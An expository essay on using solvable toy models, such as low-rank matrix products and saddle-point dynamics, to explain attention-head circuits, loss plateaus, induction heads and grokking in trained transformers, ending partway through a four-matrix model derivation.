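# Toy models as analogues for circuits inside trained transformers

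## Attention heads, circuits and training curves

In machine learning, a toy model is a model small or simple enough to solve on paper, or at least to understand in full, which researchers study to learn about a larger one. Much of this work concerns the transformer, the neural network architecture behind today's language models. Nobody can solve a whole trained transformer on paper, so researchers pick out a circuit, a set of weights and activations that together carry out one identifiable computation, and look for a toy model that behaves like it. The circuit they want the toy model to describe is called the target circuit.

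One of these toy models has just two vectors, trained so that multiplying each entry of one by each entry of the other reproduces a fixed table of numbers. During training, the error (the "loss") hardly changes for a while and then drops suddenly. Transformers often learn this way too. In *What needs to go right for an induction head?*, Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2024) trained a small transformer whose loss curve had a flat stretch followed by a steep fall, and compared it with a toy model of three vectors whose curve had the same shape. They proved that a saddle point (explained below) causes the flat stretch in the toy model, but wrote only that the transformer's flat stretch "may be indicative of a saddle point".

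A model of two vectors can show the same sudden drop in loss as a transformer, but the resemblance may teach us very little about the transformer, because S-shaped curves are common and also describe epidemics and the growth of bacterial colonies. We could learn a good deal more if the drop is delayed for the same reason in both systems, because the toy model would then predict how the delay changes with, say, the size of the initial weights. Telling these cases apart takes some knowledge of what a transformer contains and how training changes it.

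### What one attention head computes

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. It first replaces each token with a vector, a list of numbers whose length is the width of the model, $d_{model}$. Each later layer computes an update from the vectors at the positions in the text and adds it to them. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this running sum the residual stream. After the last layer, a matrix turns the vector at each position into a score for every token in the vocabulary. The softmax function then turns these scores into probabilities for the next token by exponentiating each score and dividing by the sum of the exponentials.

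A transformer alternates between two kinds of layer. A multi-layer perceptron (MLP) transforms the vector at each position separately, while an attention layer moves information between positions using several heads that run in parallel. Implementations usually stack the heads' results and multiply the stack by one large matrix. Elhage and colleagues point out that this is equivalent to computing each head's output separately and summing the outputs, which is why it makes sense to study a single head.

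Here $x_i$ is the residual-stream vector at position $i$, and $d_{head}$ is the width of the head, which is smaller than $d_{model}$. The head has four weight matrices. $W_Q$, $W_K$ and $W_V$ each have $d_{head}$ rows and $d_{model}$ columns, and $W_O$ has $d_{model}$ rows and $d_{head}$ columns. The head computes its output in four steps.

1. It forms a query $q_i = W_Q x_i$, a key $k_i = W_K x_i$ and a value $v_i = W_V x_i$ at every position.
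2. For position $i$ and each position $j$ up to and including $i$, it takes the score $s_{ij} = q_i \cdot k_j / \sqrt{d_{head}}$.
3. Softmax over $j$ turns the scores into attention weights $A_{ij}$, which are positive and sum to one.
4. It averages the values with those weights, $r_i = \sum_j A_{ij} v_j$, and adds $W_O r_i$ to the residual stream at position $i$.

Queries, keys and values are only intermediate results, and substitution removes them:

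$$s_{ij} = \frac{x_i^\top (W_Q^\top W_K)\, x_j}{\sqrt{d_{head}}}, \qquad \text{output}_i = \sum_j A_{ij}\, (W_O W_V)\, x_j .$$

The four matrices now appear only in pairs. The product $W_{QK} = W_Q^\top W_K$, the QK matrix, determines where the head attends. The product $W_{OV} = W_O W_V$, the OV matrix, determines what the head writes when it attends. This decomposition comes from Elhage and colleagues, who wanted it to help them understand transformers. They note that most of the algebra was not new and that running a transformer this way would be very slow. If one records the attention weights from one run and holds them fixed in a second, an attention-only transformer becomes a linear function of its input tokens, so one can examine the OV matrices without having to account for softmax.

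The split also explains some odd errors. Suppose a single head raises the probability of "mind" after "keep … in" and of "bay" after "keep … at". The QK matrix links "keep" to "in" and "at", and the OV matrix links "keep" to "mind" and "bay", but neither matrix links all three words. The head must therefore also raise the probability of "keep … in bay" and "keep … at mind". Elhage and colleagues frequently found such pairings in the weights of one-layer models, which is decent evidence that the factored description captures something about how real heads fail as well as succeed.

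Elhage and colleagues describe a simplified transformer. They left out the MLP layers, which hold about two thirds of a standard transformer's parameters, and they regard this as a drastic change. They also left out constant offsets (biases) and layer normalisation, the rescaling of vectors before each layer, which they consider more superficial. A toy model of an attention head based on this description has all of these omissions in addition to any of its own.

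### Why the QK and OV matrices have limited rank

In a model of width 512 with heads of width 128, the key matrix $W_K$ and the query matrix $W_Q$ each have 128 rows and 512 columns. Their product is a 512-by-512 matrix with 262,144 entries, but the two factors have only 131,072 entries in total, so the entries of the product cannot all vary independently.

Before the head computes an attention score, $W_K$ maps $x_j$ from 512 dimensions to 128. This sends at least 384 independent directions in the residual stream to zero, so changing $x_j$ along any of them doesn't affect the score. The OV matrix has the same bottleneck, because $W_V$ also maps the vector to 128 dimensions, and the output of $W_O$ therefore lies in a space of at most 128 dimensions.

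The rank of a matrix is the number of independent directions in its output, so both products have rank at most 128. *Paying Attention to Facts* (Wong, 2025) states the same bound for the larger matrices that map vocabulary to vocabulary. Their rank cannot exceed the head's inner dimension, however many tokens there are. Writing a matrix as a product of two thinner ones is called a low-rank factorisation, and every attention head contains two. Elhage and colleagues give typical ratios of head width to model width between about one tenth and one hundredth, so one to four is high.

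Rank counts directions without regard to how much each one matters. Singular values measure that. Consider

$$M = \begin{pmatrix} 2 & 1 \\ 1 & 2 \end{pmatrix}.$$

It sends the vector (1, 1) to (3, 3) and the vector (1, −1) to itself. In other words it stretches one direction by a factor of 3 and a perpendicular direction by a factor of 1, and these two factors are its singular values. Any matrix has such a set of perpendicular input directions, which it sends to perpendicular output directions, and the number of nonzero stretching factors equals the rank. Here the rank is 2. Dropping the smaller factor leaves

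$$M_1 = \begin{pmatrix} 1.5 & 1.5 \\ 1.5 & 1.5 \end{pmatrix},$$

which has rank 1, since it is the column (1.5, 1.5) times the row (1, 1). No other rank-1 matrix comes closer to $M$ in total squared error, and the error that remains is exactly 1, the square of the singular value left out. If $M$ were the ideal QK matrix for some task in a model of width two, a head of width one could do no better by this measure than $M_1$.

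The head width only sets an upper limit on the rank of a trained QK matrix. With a head width of 128, the matrix could have 128 singular values of similar size, or three large ones and 125 close to zero. Determining which occurs requires measuring the singular values of trained heads.

For any invertible 128-by-128 matrix $R$, replacing $W_K$ with $R W_K$ and $W_Q$ with $(R^{-1})^\top W_Q$ changes neither the QK matrix nor the head's behaviour. But training adjusts $W_K$ and $W_Q$ rather than their product, and the effect of a small change to one depends on the current value of the other. Two heads with identical QK matrices can therefore learn at different speeds as training continues.

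### Loss curves, gradient flow and saddle points

A loss measures how badly a model predicts. For language models it is usually the average of $-\log p$, where $p$ is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. This quantity is zero when $p = 1$ and about 0.69 when $p = 1/2$. The training loss is the average over the examples used for training, and the test loss is the average over examples held back. Gradient descent lowers the training loss in steps. Each step computes the gradient, the list of slopes of the loss with respect to every weight, and moves the weights $\theta$ slightly in the direction that lowers the loss.

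Theorists mostly study an idealised version called gradient flow,

$$\frac{d\theta}{dt} = -\nabla L(\theta),$$

which is gradient descent in the limit of very small steps. It turns training into a differential equation, and for simple models one can solve it. Practical training takes finite steps on random batches of data, usually with an optimiser such as Adam that rescales the slopes, so a result about gradient flow needs checking before anyone applies it to a real run.

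A plateau is a stretch of training in which the loss hardly changes before it drops. Gopalani and Hu (2025) give a clear example in *What Happens During the Loss Plateau?*, where they trained a transformer with one layer and one head. Given a sequence of 16 numbers, the model had to output the first number and then the sum, modulo 17, of each neighbouring pair. It soon got the first output right, since that only requires copying, but the overall loss stayed high for a while and then fell abruptly.

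The network's internals changed more gradually. Gopalani and Hu measured the share of the head's attention that fell on the positions needed for the correct solution. It rose from near 0 to near 0.8 over training, and was already climbing between steps 50 and 150, while the loss barely moved. A quantity like this, which is computed from a network's internals and changes smoothly before a sudden change in performance, is called a progress measure. Multiplying the attention on the correct positions by ten from the start of training made the model converge sooner, while multiplying it by 0.2 or 0.5 prolonged the plateau. When Gopalani and Hu fixed the embeddings and the query and key weights at their final values and retrained the later layers from scratch, the plateau almost disappeared. Starting with the trained MLP did not have this effect. At least in this task, the model is slow to learn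 where to attend. The QK matrix is therefore a sensible place to look for a target circuit, though these results do not explain why it is slow to learn.

The most popular theoretical explanation for a plateau followed by a sharp drop in the loss is a saddle point, a setting of the weights where the gradient is zero but moving in some direction still lowers the loss. The standard example is $L(x, y) = x^2 - y^2$ near the origin, where the surface curves up along $x$ and down along $y$. Under gradient flow, $x$ shrinks like $e^{-2t}$ and $y$ grows like $e^{2t}$. If $x$ starts at 1 and $y$ at 0.001, the loss falls from 1 to about 0.02 by time 1, stays within about 0.02 of zero until time 2.5, and then drops rapidly, reaching −1 just before time 3.5. $y$ grows at the same exponential rate throughout, but at first it is too small to have a noticeable effect on the loss. Starting $y$ a thousand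 times smaller lengthens the plateau by about 3.5 units of time.

Real networks can pass several saddles in a row, a pattern called saddle-to-saddle dynamics. In *Saddle-to-Saddle Dynamics Explains a Simplicity Bias Across Neural Network Architectures*, Zhang, Saxe and Latham (2026) show that the loss alternates between plateaus and drops in several kinds of fully connected and convolutional networks and in linear self-attention, which is attention without the softmax. They prove that a point where a narrow network's gradient is zero reappears, typically as a saddle, in any wider network of the same design. With each drop, the network starts using more of its units, which in linear self-attention are heads.

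A plateau alone is not enough to show that training is near a saddle. Softmax could also cause one, because it can make gradients very small by itself. To exclude this, Gopalani and Hu used linear attention in their main experiments. They found similar results when they restored softmax, so softmax cannot be the only cause, though it may contribute where it is present. The initial weights and the optimiser also matter. Zhang and colleagues note that changing only the initialisation can make the same architectures learn along smooth exponential curves with no plateaus. *To Use or not to Use Muon* (2026) reports that a simplified form of Muon, an optimiser that evens out the singular values of each weight update, eliminates the one-head-at-a-time growth that gradient flow produces in linear attention.

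The proofs also don't cover language models, only linear networks and some two-layer nonlinear ones on particular data. *Learning Neural Networks by Neuron Pursuit* (2025) describes saddle-to-saddle dynamics over a whole training run as an open problem, especially in deeper networks. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) write in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the internal mechanisms of neural networks, that attention heads' specialisation during training may be related to saddles, but that nobody has fully established this in realistic transformers.

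### Induction heads and grokking

Most attempts to match a toy model to a transformer's training curve concern one of two phenomena, the first of which is the formation of induction heads. An induction head is an attention head that finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and copies what followed it, so that after "[A][B] … [A]" the model gives [B] a higher probability. In *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022) found that these heads form within a short window early in training, which shows up as a bump in the training loss.

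In grokking, a network begins to generalise to unseen examples long after it has fitted its training examples. The usual demonstration is a small transformer learning addition modulo a fixed number.

The loss curves for induction heads and grokking look alike, but the plateau and drop occur in the training loss when induction heads form and in the test loss in grokking, long after the training loss has fallen. The two losses can separate only if the network sees the same examples repeatedly. Gopalani and Hu drew 256 fresh sequences at every step, so their training and test losses practically coincided. A saddle that stalls the training loss could therefore directly explain the plateau before induction heads form, but not the one in grokking. Comparing a toy model with grokking first requires deciding what in the toy model corresponds to the held-out test examples.

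## What a toy model can match, and what would show that it does

The claim that a toy model "behaves like" a transformer is too vague to test. It could mean that their loss or accuracy curves have the same shape, that their weights change in the same way during training, that they end up representing their inputs in the same way, or that they compute their answers by the same algorithm. A toy model can match a transformer in one of these respects but not the others, so anyone who proposes a toy model should first say which they mean.

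### Four kinds of match

Training curves are the easiest thing for a toy model to match. Levi, Beck and Bar Sinai (2023), in *Grokking in Linear Estimators*, trained a linear network to imitate another linear network on random inputs, and it grokked: its test accuracy rose long after its training accuracy. They argue that the accuracy measure can produce this delay without any switch from memorising to understanding. Suppose the training error shrinks like $e^{-10t}$ and the test error like $e^{-t}$, and an answer counts as correct once its error is below 0.01. Training accuracy then jumps at about time 0.46 and test accuracy at about 4.6, although both errors have been falling steadily from the start. *To Grok Grokking* (2026) proves that grokking occurs in ridge regression, a linear method with a penalty on large weights, and *Grokking Beyond Neural Networks* (2023) found it in Gaussian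 processes, a statistical method that needs no neural network. All of these models reproduce the delay without anything like a transformer's internals.

Matching the course of learning means matching which parts of the weights grow, in what order and how fast. Deep linear networks, which multiply several weight matrices together with no nonlinearity in between, match this quite well. They learn the components of a task one at a time, starting with those that have the largest singular values, and *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (Simon, Kunin et al., 2026) points out that nonlinear networks also tend to learn simpler functions first. But the matrices in a deep linear network multiply out to a single matrix, so it can't carry out any algorithm that needs a nonlinearity. Its loss curve may not match either, because when a task has hundreds of components of similar size, the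 separate drops in loss overlap and the overall loss falls smoothly.

The reverse also happens. Simon and colleagues reproduce an experiment in which a network of 200 neurons learned to imitate a network of three. When the experimenters multiplied the larger network's output by 0.1, its weights grew and lined up with the directions of the three neurons. When they multiplied the output by 30, the weights barely moved, but the loss still fell.

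A match in the final representation is weaker evidence than it looks. In *Not all solutions are created equal*, Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025) worked out every pair of matrices that solves a given task in networks of the form $\hat{y} = W_2 W_1 x$. There are many such pairs, for much the same reason that different query and key weights can give the same QK matrix. Their hidden layers can differ widely. Braun and colleagues picked a solution in which the hidden representations of a set of items formed the shape of an elephant, and the network still placed every item correctly in a hierarchy. Networks with the same hidden representations can also produce different outputs.

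Much of this freedom disappears if the weights are as small as possible overall, or if the network has to tolerate noise in its weights. The training data then determine how similar any two items' representations are. Requiring the network to generalise well does not have this effect. Two networks can therefore have similar representations partly because training kept both sets of weights small.

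Networks can also share a representation and use it differently. Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, trained small transformers on addition modulo 59. These networks usually represent each number $a$ as a point on a circle, at the angle $wa$, where $w$ is a multiple of $2\pi/59$. What Zhong and colleagues call the Clock algorithm adds the two angles and gives each possible answer $c$ the score $\cos(w(a+b-c))$. Their Pizza algorithm averages the two points instead. The midpoint of two points on a unit circle lies at a distance $|\cos(w(a-b)/2)|$ from the centre, so the score becomes

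$$|\cos(w(a-b)/2)|\,\cos(w(a+b-c)),$$

which is close to zero for every answer when $a$ and $b$ are nearly opposite each other. In a network with constant attention, reduced to one circle at a time, the Pizza formula explained about 99% of the variance in the scores and the Clock formula about 75%.

Later work disputes that trained networks divide into these two types. Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, downloaded two of the original networks and examined the inputs to their MLP neurons. If the supposed Clock network had added the angles by that point, the inputs would have formed a circle. They formed a filled disc, as in the Pizza network. The two networks' outputs still differ, since the correct answer's score depends strongly on $a-b$ in one and only weakly in the other. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for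 Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) describes both as carrying out the same, more abstract procedure, an approximate form of the Chinese remainder theorem, which recovers a number from its remainders under several divisors. Whether two networks use "the same algorithm" therefore depends on how much detail the description includes.

A toy model can match a trained transformer's algorithm without matching anything about how that transformer learned. In *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, Sun and Toneva (2026) wrote transformers' weights directly to implement six methods for checking whether a list is a permutation. Such a transformer could use exactly the same algorithm as a trained one, but it has no training curve to compare.

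### From toy model to small transformer to language model

The argument from a toy model to a claim about language models has two steps, though researchers often treat them as one. The first goes from a solvable model to a small transformer trained on an artificial task. This step could fail mainly because of what the toy model omits, such as softmax, layer normalisation, the MLPs and the other heads. Researchers can check fairly thoroughly whether these omissions matter, because they can retrain a small transformer hundreds of times and look at every weight.

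The second step is from the small transformer to a large language model, which has far more parameters, learns from natural text and acquires thousands of abilities at once. This step needs its own evidence, such as Sun and Toneva's finding that, on one name-completion task, models of different sizes matched within a family but not between families.

Each step needs its own evidence. Olsson and colleagues observed that induction heads form abruptly in language models, but this doesn't show whether Singh and colleagues' three-vector model correctly explains the delay in their small transformer. Even if the three-vector model fit that transformer perfectly, something else could delay induction heads in a model trained on web text. Someone who is 70% sure of each step, and treats them as independent, should be only about 50% sure that both hold.

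### Tests in rising order of strength

Suppose someone claims that a saddle point delays learning in an attention head, as it does in a toy model. A similar-looking learning curve is the weakest evidence for this. A plateau followed by a drop rules out explanations that predict steady improvement, but softmax or a threshold in the accuracy measure could also produce that shape.

A predicted number is harder to get right by accident. In a product of two small factors, each factor grows at a rate proportional to the other, so growth is exponential and starting ten times smaller adds a fixed amount of time to the plateau. In a product of three, each grows at a rate proportional to the product of the other two, so starting ten times smaller makes the plateau about ten times longer. Both models produce a plateau and a sudden drop, but measuring the plateau at several initial scales would rule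 out at least one of them. Levi and colleagues derived predictions of this kind for linear networks, including how the delay before grokking depends on the number of training examples and the initial weights.

A toy model needs to predict more than the general form of a law. The test loss of large models falls as a power law in their size, data and computing power, and Simon and colleagues list several explanations, based on the dimension of the data, the way networks pack features together, or power laws already present in the task. Since all of these explanations predict a power law, that prediction doesn't favour one over the others, and no existing theory reliably predicts the exponents in realistic settings.

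Checking the weights for the predicted structure rules out explanations that get the timing right but put the cause in the wrong part of the network. If the toy model implies that a head's QK matrix gains a large singular value with each drop in the loss, and the matrix gains none, the bottleneck is somewhere else. A positive result is less decisive, because a low-rank QK matrix at the end of training has several possible causes. Simon and colleagues name small initial weights, greater depth, noise from small batches and penalties on large weights as factors that all push networks towards low rank. Measuring the singular values throughout training helps narrow down the cause, because the toy model also predicts when each one should appear.

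The structure could also be present and do almost nothing. Zhong and colleagues found six circles in the embeddings of one network, and an intervention showed that three of them were enough for 99.7% accuracy, while the other three reached only 16.7%. Barez and colleagues recommend removing the components thought to produce a behaviour to see whether it suffers, and separately removing everything else to see whether it survives. They compare both results with those for random sets of components of the same size, because deleting almost anything from a network does some damage. These tests apply to a trained network. Testing a claim about learning requires interventions during training, such as clamping, which holds part of the computation fixed while the rest learns.

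Even when an explanation passes all these tests, other explanations may fit the same evidence. Barez and colleagues give the example of networks trained on group operations, a family of tasks that includes modular addition. Chughtai and colleagues proposed an explanation in 2023, Stander and colleagues argued in 2024 that it was incomplete and offered another, and Wu and colleagues showed in 2025 that both were incomplete. The best way to separate such explanations is to find a case where their predictions differ, write down each prediction, and only then run the experiment. Writing the predictions down first also excludes explanations flexible enough to fit any result.

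Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues came close to doing this. They proved that, under certain assumptions, the inputs to the first MLP layer must form either a disc or a torus (the surface of a doughnut). They found a torus in a network that receives the two numbers side by side, which nobody had reported in these networks before. Their assumptions came from earlier measurements of similar networks, so the test was not fully independent.

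### The case for solvable models

Simon and colleagues argue that a theory of deep learning, which they call "learning mechanics", is taking shape. One of their five lines of evidence is solvable models, which they compare with the harmonic oscillator (a mass on a spring) and the hydrogen atom. Physicists can solve both exactly and use them to build intuition about much more complicated systems. Simon and colleagues also think deep learning suits this approach unusually well, since researchers know the equations of training and can record every weight. One objection is that the objects theorists understand are very primitive next to large language models. They reply that understanding the building blocks is useful long before anyone can explain the whole. For example, theory about how training settings should scale with a network's width already lets developers tune a small model and reuse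 the settings in a large one.

The harmonic oscillator is useful across physics because almost any system close to a stable equilibrium has a restoring force nearly proportional to its displacement. The approximation is good for small movements and gets worse for larger ones. A similar argument applies in part to neural networks. While the weights are small, the inputs to each nonlinearity are small too, and a smooth nonlinearity is nearly linear over a short range. A deep linear network should therefore describe early training from small weights fairly well, and become less accurate as the weights grow. This argument doesn't cover later training, or nonlinearities with a kink at zero, such as the widely used ReLU.

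Simon and colleagues want theorists to state limits of this sort. One of their seven requirements for learning mechanics is that it be "humble", meaning solid in what it describes and explicit about what it cannot, because every branch of physics breaks down outside certain conditions. They acknowledge such limits in their own examples. Linearised networks, which treat the output as a linear function of small changes in the weights, don't learn new features, so they often lead to overly pessimistic predictions of how much data a real network needs. Models that are nonlinear in both weights and inputs each capture only part of what happens.

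They also expect the theory to fail in many "small-scale, handcrafted" cases. A one-layer transformer trained on addition modulo 59 is both small and handcrafted, so a toy model's success or failure on it would not settle whether the toy model is right about large models.

A more basic worry is that theorists choose these models because they can solve them. The classic solution for deep linear networks, by Saxe and colleagues in 2014, assumes that the components of the input are uncorrelated and equally variable, and that the initial weights already line up with the task. These assumptions split the equations into parts that can be solved separately, but language data look nothing like this. If a theorist tries twenty simplifications and publishes the two that lead to a solution, the choice is better evidence of which equations can be solved than of how transformers work. Simon and colleagues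 concede that much classical theory relied on highly simplified data and that its predictions fell short of practice, and they hope that research on circuits will supply better targets. Theorists would then have better phenomena to explain, but they would still be choosing among the models they can solve.

### How it possibly works and how it actually works

The philosophers Reutlinger, Hangleiter and Hartmann (2016) argue in *Understanding (With) Toy Models* that simplifying a model to make it solvable is not a fault in itself. They discuss a model of the solar system that contains only the Sun and one planet, leaving out the others purely to keep the calculation manageable. The model belongs to Newtonian mechanics, a well-confirmed theory that astronomers can use to put the other planets back and improve the prediction. Reutlinger and colleagues call this an embedded toy model. They argue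 that such a model can explain how a phenomenon actually comes about, provided that the surrounding theory justifies the simplifications and that the model, interpreted in light of that theory, is at least approximately true.

Thomas Schelling's model of racial segregation has no such theory behind it. Agents of two colours live on a grid, and an agent moves if fewer than about 30% of its neighbours share its colour. Segregated neighbourhoods soon appear. This shows that segregation can arise without strongly racist attitudes, but not that it arose this way in Chicago, because the model ignores income and education, which may have made a difference there. Reutlinger and colleagues say it provides "how-possibly" understanding, which they value for establishing what is possible, suggesting more realistic models and teaching. *Probing Possibilities* similarly argues that models of this kind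 should not be judged mainly by their accuracy about one particular system.

Like Schelling's grid, Levi and colleagues' linear network is a counterexample. It shows that grokking can happen without a switch from memorising to understanding, but not whether transformers make such a switch. A transformer could add using the Clock algorithm, but Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues conclude that the algorithm "does not occur naturally in practice".

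Toy models of attention heads fall between the planet and the grid. Both the toy model and the transformer learn by gradient descent, just as two bodies and nine both follow Newton's laws, so researchers know exactly which parts the toy model leaves out. But while astronomers can calculate roughly how much Jupiter disturbs the Earth's orbit, no general theory gives the size of the effect that softmax or layer normalisation would have on a toy model's predictions. Researchers mostly have to add the missing parts back and test whether the prediction still holds.

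Each restored part also makes the model harder to understand. Reutlinger and colleagues mention a model of unemployment in Stockholm with 87,924 agents, which is much more realistic than Schelling's but probably too complex for anyone to grasp. Researchers can therefore restore only so much before they lose the benefit of a toy model. But until they have restored at least the parts most likely to matter, a solved model of an attention head shows only how its plateau could arise.

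## Reducing an attention head to a product of low-rank matrices

The reduced model of an attention head consists of two thin matrices, which gradient descent adjusts until their product matches a fixed target matrix. Its connection to a transformer isn't obvious, because it has no tokens, softmax or next-token predictions. But one can derive it from a transformer's loss in a few steps, each of which needs an assumption.

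### Freezing the rest of the network

Let $M$ be the QK or OV matrix of one head. The network's loss depends on $M$ and all the other weights, and training changes them all at once. If we fix every other weight at its final trained value, the loss becomes a function of $M$ alone, $L(M)$.

*Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient* (Wang, Hoogland and colleagues, 2024) treats the loss of a two-layer transformer as a function of one head's weights, with all other weights held fixed, and measures how much the loss rises when that head's weights move. It repeats the measurement throughout training, each time with the other weights at their current values, whereas the reduced model fixes them once.

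Other theorists also freeze parts of a head. *Faster Query-Key Learning Sharpens Attention in Self-Attention Models* (2026) holds the attention weights fixed to study the value and output weights, and describes this as a diagnostic and "not a realistic training regime". *From Condensation to Rank Collapse* (2025) analyses a stage of training in which the gradients for the query and key weights are of order $\delta$, a small number, while those for the value and MLP weights are of order $\delta^2$. The value and MLP weights therefore move so slowly that one can treat them as fixed. This argument supports freezing the weights around a QK matrix during that stage, but not those around an OV matrix.

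Because the OV matrix is frozen at its fully trained values, the QK matrix gets a useful gradient from the first step, which it would not get in a real transformer. If the OV matrix were zero, the head would write nothing wherever it attended, and the loss would not depend on the QK matrix.

### Expanding the loss around a target

Let $M^*$ be the matrix that minimises $L$, and let $\Delta = M - M^*$. A second-order Taylor expansion gives

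$$L(M) \approx L(M^*) + \langle G, \Delta \rangle + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathrm{vec}(\Delta)^\top H\,\mathrm{vec}(\Delta).$$

Here $G$ is the gradient at $M^*$, $\langle G, \Delta \rangle$ is the sum of the products of matching entries of $G$ and $\Delta$, and $\mathrm{vec}(\Delta)$ lists the entries of $\Delta$ in one column. $H$ is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives, which describes how sharply the loss curves in each direction. In a model of width 512, $H$ has about 69 billion entries.

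The gradient term vanishes because $M^*$ is a minimum over all matrices, which assumes that the head is wide enough to represent the best one. Training a head of width 128 can only reach matrices of rank 128 or less. If a matrix of higher rank would do better, $G$ would not be zero at the trained matrix.

In *Up or Down?*, Nagel, Amjad and colleagues (2020) follow much the same steps to round the weights of a trained network so that they take up less memory. They expand the loss, drop the gradient because training has converged, and ignore interactions between layers. They write that the expansion is good as long as the change in the weights is "not too large". Rounding moves each weight by less than the gap between two neighbouring allowed values. The reduced model, however, starts with $M$ close to zero, so its distance from $M^*$ is about the size of $M^*$ itself, and the expansion is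 not guaranteed to hold that far away.

A small example shows how wrong the expansion can be. Suppose $M$ is a single number $m$, the network gives some token the probability $1/(1+e^{-m})$, and that token is correct 99% of the time. The loss is lowest at $m^* = \ln 99$, or about 4.6. At $m = 0$, the true loss is 0.64 above its minimum, but the expansion gives only 0.10. The slope, which determines how fast $m$ changes during training, is about 0.49 in the true loss and 0.045 in the expansion, so the expansion makes early learning more than ten times too slow.

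The quadratic approximation can also overestimate how fast the loss grows. In *Beyond the Quadratic Approximation*, Ma, Kunin and colleagues (2022) found that the loss of image classifiers grew more slowly than a quadratic along the gradient direction near a minimum. They conclude that the approximation usually holds only very close to the minimum. The reduced model also uses a single fixed curvature throughout, but the curvature of language models changes during training. In *How Does Local Landscape Geometry Evolve in Language Model Pre-Training?*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) trained models with 93 million and 170 million parameters and found that the largest curvatures were high just after the first update and then fell sharply. Their theory assumes a quadratic loss only for the late phase, when the model stays near a minimum.

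### Assuming equal curvature

The next step replaces the Hessian with a single number. If the loss curves equally in every direction, $H$ is a constant $c$ times the identity matrix, and

$$L(M) \approx L(M^*) + \frac{c}{2}\,\|M - M^*\|_F^2,$$

where $\|\cdot\|_F^2$ is the sum of the squared entries. The constant $c$ only changes the speed of learning, so one can set it to 1. The cost is that the model then predicts relative times, such as one component taking twice as long as another, but not numbers of training steps.

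Whether the curvature could really be equal depends on which matrix $M$ is. For a layer that computes $z = Mx$, Nagel and colleagues give the Hessian as

$$H = \mathbb{E}\left[x x^\top \otimes \nabla_z^2 L\right],$$

where $\otimes$ multiplies every entry of one matrix by every entry of the other. The curvature is equal if the inputs are whitened, meaning that their components are uncorrelated with mean zero and variance one, and if the loss is equally sensitive to every component of $z$. With frozen attention weights, the OV matrix is a layer of this kind, acting on the averages $\sum_j A_{ij} x_j$. It is these averages that have to be whitened, and not the individual token vectors.

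Equal curvature for the QK matrix requires stronger assumptions. *What Does It Mean to Be a Transformer?* (Ormaniec, Dangel and Singh, 2024) derives the exact Hessian of a self-attention layer with a squared loss. The block for the value weights has the same form as in an ordinary linear layer, but the blocks for the query and key weights also contain the value weights and derivatives of the softmax. One can get equal curvature by removing the softmax and measuring the squared error of the attention scores directly. If $x_i$ and $x_j$ are whitened and independent, the average of $(x_i^\top \Delta\, x_j)^2$ is then exactly $\|\Delta\|_F^2$. But the words in a text depend on each other, and attention would be of little use without that dependence.

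Nagel and colleagues' experiments illustrate how unequal curvature can be. If it were equal, the best way to round weights would be to round each one to its nearest allowed value, since this minimises the squared distance. When they rounded the first layer of an image classifier at random, 48 of 100 attempts beat rounding to nearest. The best attempt reached 63% accuracy, compared with 52% for rounding to nearest.

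Some directions may not affect the loss at all. Wong gives the example of five subjects, each paired with its own predicate, where every pair has the same answer. A table with ones for these pairs and zeros elsewhere has rank 5. But the other 20 combinations never come up, so a model can give the same answer to everything, and a table of ones has rank 1. Equal curvature would penalise errors on the 20 unused combinations as heavily as errors on the five real ones, so a toy model could end up with a target of much higher rank than the task requires.

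### Writing the matrix as a product

So far $M$ could be any matrix. In an attention head it is a product of two thin ones, so the reduced model minimises

$$L(U, V) = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\|U V^\top - M^*\|_F^2,$$

where $U$ and $V$ have $d_{model}$ rows and $d_{head}$ columns. For the QK matrix, $U = W_Q^\top$ and $V = W_K^\top$. For the OV matrix, $U = W_O$ and $V = W_V^\top$. Under gradient flow, the two factors change according to

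$$\frac{dU}{dt} = (M^* - UV^\top)\,V, \qquad \frac{dV}{dt} = (M^* - UV^\top)^\top U,$$

usually from small random starting values. Each factor appears in the other's equation, so the product learns differently from a matrix that gradient descent adjusts directly. *High-Dimensional Learning Dynamics of Attention-Indexed Models* (2026) compares an attention matrix trained directly with the factorisations $WW^\top$ and $UV^\top$ and finds that these two also behave differently from each other.

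*Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning* (Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli, 2013) derives the same equations from a linear network with two weight matrices and whitened inputs. The derivation needs no Taylor expansion because the squared error of a linear network is exactly quadratic in the product of its matrices. The target for that product is the correlation between the inputs and the desired outputs, which researchers can calculate from the data before training. An attention head's target depends on what the rest of the network learns, so in practice researchers have to get $M^*$ from the trained network. They can then use the reduced model to predict how the head approaches $M^*$, but not what $M^*$ will be.

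The last assumption is that $M^*$ has low rank, with only a few nonzero singular values. *High-Dimensional Learning Dynamics of Attention-Indexed Models* argues that low-rank theories don't capture real attention matrices, whose rank grows with model width. How much this matters for a single head depends on how designers scale their models. If head width stays at 128 as models get wider, each head's matrices have low rank relative to model width, but 128 components are still far more than the few assumed here.

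A low-rank QK matrix also restricts a real head less than one might expect, because softmax can raise the rank. In one of Wong's examples, a rank-1 QK matrix produces a three-way table of attention weights with rank 4.

### A model with four matrices

The reduced model trains the QK matrix or the OV matrix as if the other were already correct. A larger toy model trains both at once, writing the head as

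$$(A \cdot B) \otimes (C \cdot D).$$

All four letters stand for thin weight matrices. The product $P = A \cdot B$ plays the part of the QK matrix, and $R = C \cdot D$ that of the OV matrix. The notation resembles Elhage and colleagues' formula for a head, $A \otimes W_O W_V$, but their $A$ is the table of attention weights, which the head computes afresh for each text. The toy model has no text and drops the softmax. Its loss is the squared distance from a target head $P^* \otimes R^*$, which works out as

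$$\|P\|_F^2\,\|R\|_F^2 - 2\,\langle P, P^* \rangle \langle R, R^* \rangle + \|P^*\|_F^2\,\|R^*\|_F^2.$$

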